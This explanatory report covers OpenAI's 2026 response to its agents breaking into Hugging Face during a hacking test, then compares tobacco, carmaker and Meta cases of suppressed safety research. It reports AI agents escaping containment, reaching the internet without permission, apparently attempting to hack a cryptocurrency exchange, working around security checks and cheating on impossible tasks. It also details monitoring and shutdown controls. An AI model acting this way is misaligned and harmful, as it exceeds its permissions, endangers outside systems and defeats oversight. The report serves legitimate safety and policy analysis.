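In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research explains in a commentary from CNAS (2026), an American think tank, that companies face stronger pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than ones that stay within their own systems. OpenAI admitted its role and slowed its research, so this case gives outsiders an unusually detailed view of how a frontier company responds to a public failure.

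| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet, and paused some training for two weeks |
| August 7 | Paused internal work on its coming Astra model that did not meet stricter security standards |
| August 18 | Announced the two-week pause, new monitoring and a rewrite of its safety framework, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
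| August 26 | Published a technical report and described new alignment training |
| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and testing of its most capable models again |
| September 28 | Published guidelines for the safety evidence it should have before training continues |
| November 16 | Announced that outside assessors would work inside the company |
| November 18 | Described the safeguards then in force |

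The first pause covered reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI planned to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. The exact dates are uncertain because OpenAI did not answer a question about when the slowdown began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

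### What the new monitoring costs

OpenAI now runs detectors on a model's internal activity at every step as it writes. If something looks suspicious, more powerful AI systems examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the compute used for monitoring as "a fifth of the machine", but monitoring takes a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute. Suppose OpenAI uses 100 units of compute for research, and 40 of them run models that it has to monitor. Monitoring would add a fifth of those 40, or 8 units, which is about 7% of the new total. That would still be more than the 6% that Anthropic reported for all of its safety work in one week of July. If OpenAI counted monitoring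 as safety work, it could report a large rise in compute used for safety without studying any new questions.

Experts told Fortune that the investigation probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. OpenAI spends that much on research compute in 7 to 26 hours, at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2024. Delaying frontier training probably cost far more, but OpenAI has described that cost only as "great".

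### What OpenAI had carried out by November

The August security changes did not prevent another escape on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) concludes that the earlier improvements were insufficient. The incident may have been larger than OpenAI reported, because the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

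Monitoring worked better than containment. OpenAI's monitors detected the September escape, and the company stopped the affected work the same day. Before the July break-in, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission as early as late May, but the company did not respond adequately.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarizes the company's November account, which makes it possible to check several of the August plans.

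| August plan | Position in November |
|---|---|
| Monitor training and tests in which the more capable models use tools | OpenAI reports monitoring all activity by its frontier research models, and all internal use of models with tools |
| Have staff pause suspicious work if they can't rule out a problem within 30 minutes of an alert | Work pauses automatically if a research model reaches the internet, and a control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction |
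| Isolate risky work from the internet | OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out |
| Rewrite the safety framework | Models must pass a safety review before each new stage of use, but OpenAI still rated new models by the old framework's "High" and "Critical" levels |
| Expand alignment training | OpenAI tests whether models behave as intended before employees use them, but has given no figures for how much the research has grown |

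The faster shutdown is a substantial improvement, because in August an agent could have kept working for an hour after OpenAI's system flagged a problem. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

These are still the company's own descriptions. OpenAI does not claim that its test environments are impossible to breach. It resumed work on its most capable models on October 1, but it is unclear whether the largest run, still on hold in late August, has started. The company showed some willingness to delay products by holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards.

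### Which changes affect the research agenda

OpenAI's changes can be divided into measures to limit damage, rules for supervising tests, and research into causes. If a heater caught fire in a manufacturer's test room, for example, the company could install sprinklers, forbid employees to leave a test unattended, or study why the heater overheated. Only the study would change its research agenda, although the first two might prevent more damage in the next week.

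| Security | Operating rules | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation of test environments | Required monitoring | Training agents to stop when a task is broken or impossible |
| Fewer shared services and permissions | Clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run | Training agents to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents |
| Repeated simulated attacks | Safety reviews before wider use | Keeping agents within their permissions during long tasks |

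Most of what OpenAI has demonstrably done belongs in the first two columns. The boundary is not always clear, because someone had to develop the new monitors before the company could require their use. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act, which could mean new research into models' inner workings or just running more copies of an existing monitor.

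According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent that earns rewards only for completing tasks may learn to cheat when a task has no honest solution. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that also assess how the agent worked, so that an agent can earn a reward for correctly reporting that a task is impossible.

OpenAI's work on training agents to be careful about one another is the clearest sign that it has changed what it studies. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on this subject up to mid-2024, but OpenAI is now building training environments for it. However, OpenAI says the alignment work accelerates an existing program, and many of the advances were already going into its next models by late August.

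OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but has not published how many people moved, how many joined each area or whether they have returned to their old jobs. If 100 engineers spent a month repairing test environments, that would be a large safety effort but would involve little safety research. The research agenda would change more if 20 of them stayed to study how agents influence one another.

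The later guidelines could create a longer-lasting demand for research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that the company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a safety case, an organized argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. To make one for an AI model, researchers would need better ways to show that the model won't misbehave when it gets the chance. But OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would make the practice official.

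OpenAI still builds general-purpose agents, so none of these changes is an alternative development path. The company expanded its monitoring of written reasoning just as Astra made that safeguard less reliable. The detectors that examine internal activity may help because they don't depend on what the model writes.

### Why OpenAI made the changes

OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but acknowledged that the incident had made the work more urgent. Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening safeguards "in response to this incident" and, separately, because of Astra's capabilities. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had already planned some of the work and the break-in led the company to start sooner or do more.

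OpenAI's changes suggest that the break-in strongly influenced it, because they match the incident more closely than a general tightening of standards probably would have. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model mainly responsible because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. It then required monitoring for the kind of test involved. It also wrote that the incident had sharpened its focus on the behaviors that its new alignment training addresses.

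Astra's hacking ability explains other changes better. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, already required safeguards during development if a model reached the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. On August 7 OpenAI found that Astra might have reached that level for cybersecurity. It confirmed the finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, which describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI would therefore have had to restrict work on Astra even if no agent had escaped.

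Kahn puts the first training pause in late July, before the August 7 finding, so the break-in is more likely to have caused the pause. But OpenAI may have had early evidence about Astra before it announced anything. Other incidents also contributed to the changes. In July OpenAI said it had paused its employees' use of another model that had worked around security checks, and had rebuilt that model's safeguards.

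OpenAI also kept a voluntary commitment when it restricted Astra, even though doing so delayed an important product. But less than two weeks after applying the rule, it announced that it was rewriting the policy. OpenAI says the rewrite is meant to extend its safeguards. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in a similar rewrite, so the details of OpenAI's new framework will matter.

Legal exposure plausibly explains at least some of the changes. CPO Magazine describes a proposed federal law that would fine a developer up to $20 million a day for failing to shut down a rogue model when required. The maximum for one day would be 20 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Center for AI Safety reports that the events alarmed Congress and the wider public, which made new laws more likely. California sued in November, after OpenAI had made most of the changes, so the lawsuit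 cannot have caused those, though fear of one could have.

Investors could have pushed for more caution or for faster releases. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were heading toward stock-market listings. A company preparing to sell shares wants to show that it can control its products and keep releasing better ones. There is no public evidence that investors asked for the pause or the new research, although the disputed report about OpenAI's preparedness team also mentioned the planned listing.

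The break-in and the Astra finding are the best-supported explanations for OpenAI's changes, because OpenAI names both and the changes match them. Legal and financial pressure may explain why OpenAI announced the measures so prominently, but it is a weaker explanation for the decision to train agents to distrust one another, which few investors or legislators would have thought to request.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

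In early October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust their work required. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not give its specific reasons. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the break-in or to contact with METR.

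The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting, and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. In a joint letter on October 8, all three denied leaking concerns about Astra's readability to The Information and wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

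Outsiders can't judge the allegations without the evidence, and both accounts could be partly true. An employee might break a rule about confidential information while doing legitimate safety work, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble.

The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting outside assessors. That had not happened by mid-November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organizations that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR's inclusion is good evidence against a complete break with OpenAI, but little evidence of whether employees feel free to talk to the assessors.

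The effect on research is harder to observe. OpenAI lost two people who knew the incident well, and others may avoid studying problems that could embarrass the company. OpenAI now lets employees flag incidents for possible public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group considers disagreements about whether to disclose them. That group consists of OpenAI leaders, so the process may not reassure employees who distrust them.

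### Anthropic's response

Anthropic and Meta also reported incidents involving their own models. Coverage linked in Maundrill's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) says Anthropic's models had breached three companies during testing. Yet Anthropic argued in August that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's, citing a 186-page risk report and saying its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes both companies as slowing some releases, but neither as stopping.

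The comparison suggests that an escape alone doesn't make a company pause. But it can't isolate the effect of the break-in, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the attack and Astra had triggered a rule in OpenAI's own policy. Anthropic could also learn from OpenAI's failure without having one as large itself.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

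Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. Delaying one training run need not delay research, because the company can keep testing on smaller models and use the best ideas when the large run begins. Rivals can also continue in the meantime.

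The delay could help safety research even if its effect on capabilities is short. If Anthropic gives its alignment researchers six more weeks of staff time and computing power, they might solve a problem that would otherwise have remained in the next model. It would help to know how much staff time and computing power they received.

Another part of the announcement could affect the research agenda more directly. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it produced a new model every ten weeks, its capabilities researchers would be without the newest one for a fifth of the time. If safety researchers can use the model during those two weeks, they gain a small head start, which becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research.

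### Proposals to limit capabilities

OpenAI had promised in October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, to propose policies for pacing AI development through both agreements among companies and government action. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

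Such limits could change companies' research by making safety work a condition of further progress. Anthropic's first scaling policy relied on the same incentive, but a single company could abandon such a policy when rivals were close behind. A shared limit would remove that reason, as long as every serious competitor joined and complied. In Gan's model, a common limit reduces the danger far more than restraint by a single company.

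The companies would also need a way to measure ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If the model gives the right word a probability of 25% every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the probability rises to 50%, the perplexity falls to 2. A limit on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity.

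OpenAI's November study linked better text prediction to more unwritten reasoning, so setting a minimum perplexity might also help safety by slowing the loss of readable reasoning.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a company might make a model worse at predicting the kind of text in the test while leaving its useful skills intact.

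Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI's study found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, which strengthens his objection. Companies that kept to the limit might therefore build models that still reason in writing but are better at hiding what they intend. Adding tests of long tasks would make the limit harder to evade, but companies would have to agree on which tasks to include and keep those tasks out of training.

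## When pressure leads companies to avoid, hide or fake safety research

Some companies respond to pressure by leaving a danger unstudied, keeping their findings from outsiders, or making a product look safe only during tests. Lawsuits and regulation can encourage this, because its own research is often the best evidence against a company.

### When it pays not to know

Suppose a heater company thinks there is a 10% chance that its wiring is faulty. If so, the heaters the company has yet to sell will cause $60 million of fire damage, and it will pay a quarter of that. A $500,000 study would show whether the wiring is faulty, and the company could then fix any fault for $5 million. But families suing over fires in older heaters could obtain the study, and proof of the fault would cost the company another $30 million in those cases.

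| | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|
| No study | $1.5 million (10% of $15 million) |
| Study that opponents can use in court | $4 million ($0.5 million plus 10% of $35 million) |
| Study that opponents cannot use | $1 million ($0.5 million plus 10% of $5 million) |

Society gains from the study, even though the company does better without it. The study and any repair cost $1 million on average and prevent $6 million of damage. The $30 million goes from the company to people whose houses burned down, so it is not a loss to society as a whole.

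Skipping the study would no longer save the company money if it owed the extra $30 million whether or not it had done the study. Skipping it would then cost $4.5 million on average, slightly more than doing it. American courts partly apply this rule by expecting a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know. But a family would struggle to prove what a study would have found if nobody did it.

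### Lawyers in the tobacco laboratories

Cigarette companies faced this problem for decades, and their response is unusually well documented because lawsuits made their internal records public. *Decades of Deceit* (1999) recounts that Minnesota's settlement with the industry in May 1998 included the disclosure of internal documents. According to WHO, the United Nations health agency, six million documents became public that year.

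Tobacco companies' lawyers vetted internal research and told scientists not to publish results that could damage the company. They also helped choose which outside projects the industry paid for, according to *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995). One document from the Minnesota trial included a suggestion to have "the authors rewrite those sections which appear objectionable". Minnesota Daily reported that a company scientist, Scott Appleton, testified that he saw nothing inappropriate in lawyers advising on reports, especially ambiguous ones, and that a defense lawyer complained that the other side was taking documents out of context. According to Multinational Monitor's *Meet the Tobacco Papers*, industry lawyers dealt with the risk that a court would demand the files by destroying the damaging ones and avoiding writing more.

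Some companies ended whole lines of research. In 1970 R.J. Reynolds shut a laboratory that studied the effects of smoke on animals and dismissed 26 researchers. Philip Morris closed a laboratory in 1984 after its scientist Victor DeNoble had shown that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. DeNoble later told Congress that the company had made him withdraw a paper on the work.

Liggett, a smaller cigarette company, provides the clearest example of how the industry might have developed a safer product. In the 1970s, its chemist James Mold worked on a cigarette containing the metal palladium. When researchers painted its tar on the skin of mice, it caused far fewer tumors than ordinary cigarette tar. Mold later testified that lawyers attended the project's meetings and collected everyone's notes. Liggett never sold the cigarette. Advertising it as safer would have suggested that the company's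 other cigarettes were dangerous, much as a redesigned medical device can count as evidence against the old one.

In 2004 Judge Gladys Kessler refused to dismiss the US government's claim that tobacco companies had suppressed safer cigarettes. After the trial, in 2006, she ruled that the companies had "suppressed research" and "destroyed documents", but the government had not proved that they deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Such products could also fail because smokers disliked them, which is why Reynolds withdrew a cigarette that mostly heated its tobacco instead of burning it within months of launching it in 1988.

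### Carmakers that agreed not to compete

Successful research can also be inconvenient for companies. If one carmaker invents a cleaner exhaust, it shows regulators that they can demand the same from every carmaker. Its rivals then have to catch up, unless all the carmakers have agreed not to get ahead of one another.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department accused four carmakers and their trade association of making such an agreement. According to Time, the lawsuit alleged that they had been "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since as early as 1953. The main evidence was a 1955 agreement to share patents and technical data. Judge Real (1973) explains in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that no company could release information about a pollution device, or announce that it would use one, without the others' consent. So a company that spent heavily on a better device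 could not count on beating its rivals to market.

A grand jury investigated for 18 months without charging anyone with a crime. The companies settled the government's civil case in October 1969 without admitting anything. States and cities had wanted an admission to help them claim triple damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970).

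Dozens of states and cities sued anyway to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. They argued, for example, that a device to control crankcase fumes had reached California a year late and the rest of the country three years late. Judge Real assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay, but dismissed the claims in 1973 because competition law exists to protect competition in markets rather than air quality. The plaintiffs had also conceded that they did not need to prove any specific delay. As a result, no court established how much research the agreement had prevented.

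The settlement also stopped the carmakers from sharing emissions research when EPA most needed information. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let the restrictions lapse, but in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, Judge Curtis (1981) set that deal aside because the department had skipped legally required procedures. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed lawful joint research, kept the ban on agreements to delay devices, and expired after five years.

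German carmakers made a narrower agreement four decades later. Their diesel cars cleaned nitrogen oxides from the exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Using more fluid can remove more pollution, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. If every company settles on a 16-liter tank that must last 16,000 kilometers, each car can use only one liter per 1,000 kilometers, even if 1.5 liters would clean the exhaust better.

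According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated tank sizes and refill distances from 2009 to 2014. All three acknowledged taking part, and the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) notes that this was the first time the Commission had fined companies solely for colluding to restrict a technical development. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) quotes the Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, as saying that the companies "possessed the technology to reduce harmful emissions beyond what was legally required".

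In its decision, the Commission saw no reason to pursue the carmakers' joint development of software for dosing the fluid, or their discussions of a common position on future laws. By the same reasoning, AI companies would be allowed to develop a better monitor together, but not to agree to limit their monitoring to what the law requires.

### Meta's research on young users

The social media company Meta, then called Facebook, studied whether its app Instagram harmed teenage girls, and the research became evidence against the company. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked thousands of internal documents. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that on 11 of 12 issues, such as loneliness, more of the teenage girls who were struggling said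 Instagram helped than said it hurt.

A group of attorneys general began investigating after The Wall Street Journal and other newspapers reported on the leaked documents, and 29 states sued Meta in 2023 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Any company could conclude from this that it should do less research of this kind, or write less of it down.

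In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that, after the leak, company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called this a false narrative built on a few examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. That number doesn't settle the dispute, because Meta could have approved those studies and still blocked the most important ones.

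Court filings that became public two months later describe an earlier case, a 2020 project called Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. The company says the method was flawed, partly because participants already believed that Facebook was bad for them. That is a real weakness, because participants who knew they had given up Facebook might have expected to feel better. But Meta could have designed a better study if it had wanted the answer.

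The lawsuits produced several results in 2026:

| Case | Position |
|---|---|
| New Mexico | In March a jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation, and awarded $375 million |
| Young users in Los Angeles | A jury found Meta to blame for social media addiction; Meta appealed in July |
| Kentucky school district | Meta settled in May, weeks before the trial |
| States' federal case | Meta settled in August, in the second week of the trial |
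| Tucson school district | Trial due in January 2027 |

Fortune (2026) reported the New Mexico result, AP (2026) reported the appeal, and the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) gave the Tucson date. When Meta settled with the Kentucky district, it said it remained focused on its "longstanding work" to protect teenagers, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026).

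At the federal trial, the states accused Meta of covering up research showing that Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). Arturo Béjar, who used to work on child safety at Meta, testified that internal studies found far more harmful experiences among young users than the company admitted publicly. The states also argued that Meta had promoted a feature that nudges teenagers to take a break, although very few used it (Ruwitch, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*).

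Meta denied the allegations, and the settlement ended the trial before the jury could decide whether the company had hidden its findings. According to Calvert (2026), Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, while four of the states had sought roughly $200 billion. Spread evenly, the maximum payment is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

### What AI companies let their researchers publish

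AI companies have also limited what their staff can publish. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who had helped to expose errors in face-analysis software, left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, saying it ignored relevant research. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Reuters reported that month that Google had added a review for papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in one paper.

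Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers mainly protects commercial secrets, but a current employee told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company had also blocked a paper showing its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said the company had blocked another paper, on weaknesses in ChatGPT, to avoid seeming hostile to OpenAI. A person close to Google DeepMind replied that the company doesn't block papers about security flaws. Both sources are anonymous, and the employee's account suggests concern about reputation and competition more than fear of lawsuits.

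Fear of lawsuits may become a stronger reason to avoid safety research as cases against AI companies reach trial. A family suing OpenAI could cite the company's own study of loneliness among heavy ChatGPT users to show that it knew of a danger. If courts punish OpenAI more severely than a rival that did no such study, the rival's lawyers will have a good argument against doing one.

### Passing the test without doing the research

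When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that supervisors had realized in 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that both met new American emission limits and attracted enough customers. Its engineers instead wrote software that recognized the official laboratory test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The emission controls worked fully during the test but not in normal driving, when some cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars had such software.

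Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal became public in 2015 and cost the company more than €30 billion. It was separate from the agreement on fluid tanks, as Bristows' *European Commission requires diesel car makers to clean up their act* (2021) notes. The limits were strict and the test was precise, which usually strengthens a technology-forcing standard, but the test was also predictable.

There is no public evidence that a frontier AI company has programmed a model to behave well only in safety tests. The nearest known case involved a popularity ranking. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in a public contest where people choose the better of two answers. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it differed from the one the company released. The organizers said Meta should have made this clearer. A regulator could prevent this kind of substitution by testing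 the model that customers use. A model that had learned during training to recognize tests would be harder to deal with, because this could happen without anyone at the company intending it.

Companies can also take credit for safety research they haven't done. Scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so Ren and colleagues proposed defining safety research by goals separable from general improvements in capability.

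A test can track ability and still measure something important. If a larger model refuses 95% of dangerous requests instead of 90% simply because it understands them better, its users are safer, even though the company did no extra safety research. This doesn't undermine Ren and colleagues' point, which is about what the company deserves credit for and where researchers should spend their time. If a score will rise anyway as models grow, work on a problem that growth doesn't solve is more valuable.

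It is also hard to tell why the scores rise together. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, so some of the improvement may come from real safety work. Comparing finished models can't separate the effect of that work from the effect of greater capability. A company could separate them by training two copies of the same model, one with the new safety method and one without, and publishing both results.

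Later research has found more problems with the tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and recommended better measures of probability and a clear account of what each test can't measure. Many tests report only the share of questions a model gets right, so two models that each fail one question in 100 get the same score, even if one gave a rude answer and the other explained how to make a pathogen.

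### Making companies report what they find

The best evidence on compulsory reporting comes from medicine, where drug companies and researchers used to leave many disappointing trials unpublished or report only their most flattering results. Around 2000, researchers in the United States began registering trials publicly and stating in advance what they would measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large, publicly funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a clear benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published afterward. Other things changed in those years too, but the drop is what one would expect if researchers could no longer choose the best-looking result after seeing the data.

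A legal duty to publish works less well if nobody enforces it. A 2007 US law generally requires sponsors to report the results of drug and device trials within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that only 41% had been reported on time and 64% had been reported at all. The government had not fined anyone. But because the trials were registered, outsiders could still see which results were missing.

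AI companies could register safety studies in the same way before starting them, which would have made it harder for Meta to end a project such as Mercury unnoticed. But a duty to publish can also discourage research. In the heater example, a company that did the study would be certain to face the $4 million outcome, so it would have even more reason not to start. The law therefore has to require the test as well, as the EU's code of practice does for certain AI dangers. The public also has to be able to read the reports, unlike the injury reports that American device makers filed in unpublished summaries.

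### Protecting people who speak up

Employees exposed Meta's research and some of the tobacco industry's research. An anonymous source provided many of the first tobacco papers that outside researchers studied, according to *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995).

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light, employees exposed about 17%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or seen their duties change. Financial rewards seemed to encourage reporting. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The study covers financial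 fraud, which is easier to prove than a company's failure to study a danger.

California's AI law, SB 53, protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the law does not protect employees who go to a journalist or an outside evaluator, a gap that matters after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. It is too early to know whether the law has led anyone to report a concern.

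Companies can also report agreements they took part in. Daimler told the European Commission about the agreement on fluid tanks and avoided a fine of about €727 million. A similar offer to waive fines could work against an agreement among AI companies to limit safety research, but not against one company that hides its own results, because there would be no partner with a reason to report it.

### Legal shelter for honest research

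Another remedy is to stop opponents from using safety research in court. In the heater example, this lowers the expected cost of the study from $4 million to $1 million, so the company goes ahead. American pilots have a similar protection. Since 1976 they have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and regulators usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will describe their mistakes when it is safe to do so, but the count doesn't measure how many accidents the reports prevented.

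Sheltering a whole company is riskier. A broad rule would have kept the tobacco documents secret, and in the heater example it would deprive the families of $30 million if the wiring was faulty. A narrower rule could protect a study only if the company promptly gave it to a regulator and fixed the problem within a set time. The families would still lose their best evidence, so the government might have to compensate them another way, as Congress did for people injured by vaccines.

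Outside researchers also need protection, because a company can close the account of someone who tries to make its model misbehave, or threaten to sue them. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed a letter asking AI companies to promise not to do this to people who test models in good faith. A company would be most tempted to break that promise when the tests find something embarrassing.

### Letting outsiders see the data

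Outside testing exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission, and the car's software could not distinguish their test from a normal drive.

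Research that depends on a company's cooperation is weaker. Meta let academics study its platforms' effects during the 2020 US election, and the official observer, Michael Wagner, later called the arrangement "independence by permission". Other researchers found that Meta had temporarily changed its news feed during one of the experiments, which may have made the feed look less harmful than it usually was.

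The settlement with the states gives outsiders more power over Meta. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), an independent auditor can examine raw data and internal documents. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness, but it can ignore the auditor's other recommendations. IAPP reports that Meta also says it will set up an independent research foundation and share data with it from users who consent. Those users may not be typical. If teenagers who secretly use Instagram at night are less likely to consent, the foundation will underestimate how common this is.

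JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that the auditor can also see only "nonprivileged" material, which excludes confidential communications with lawyers. The tobacco companies sent research through their lawyers partly so that it would be privileged. Courts can remove the privilege when a company uses legal advice to further a fraud. A Minnesota court did so for thousands of tobacco documents, but only after years of litigation. The states could reduce the problem by requiring Meta to list every study it starts, including those its lawyers commission.
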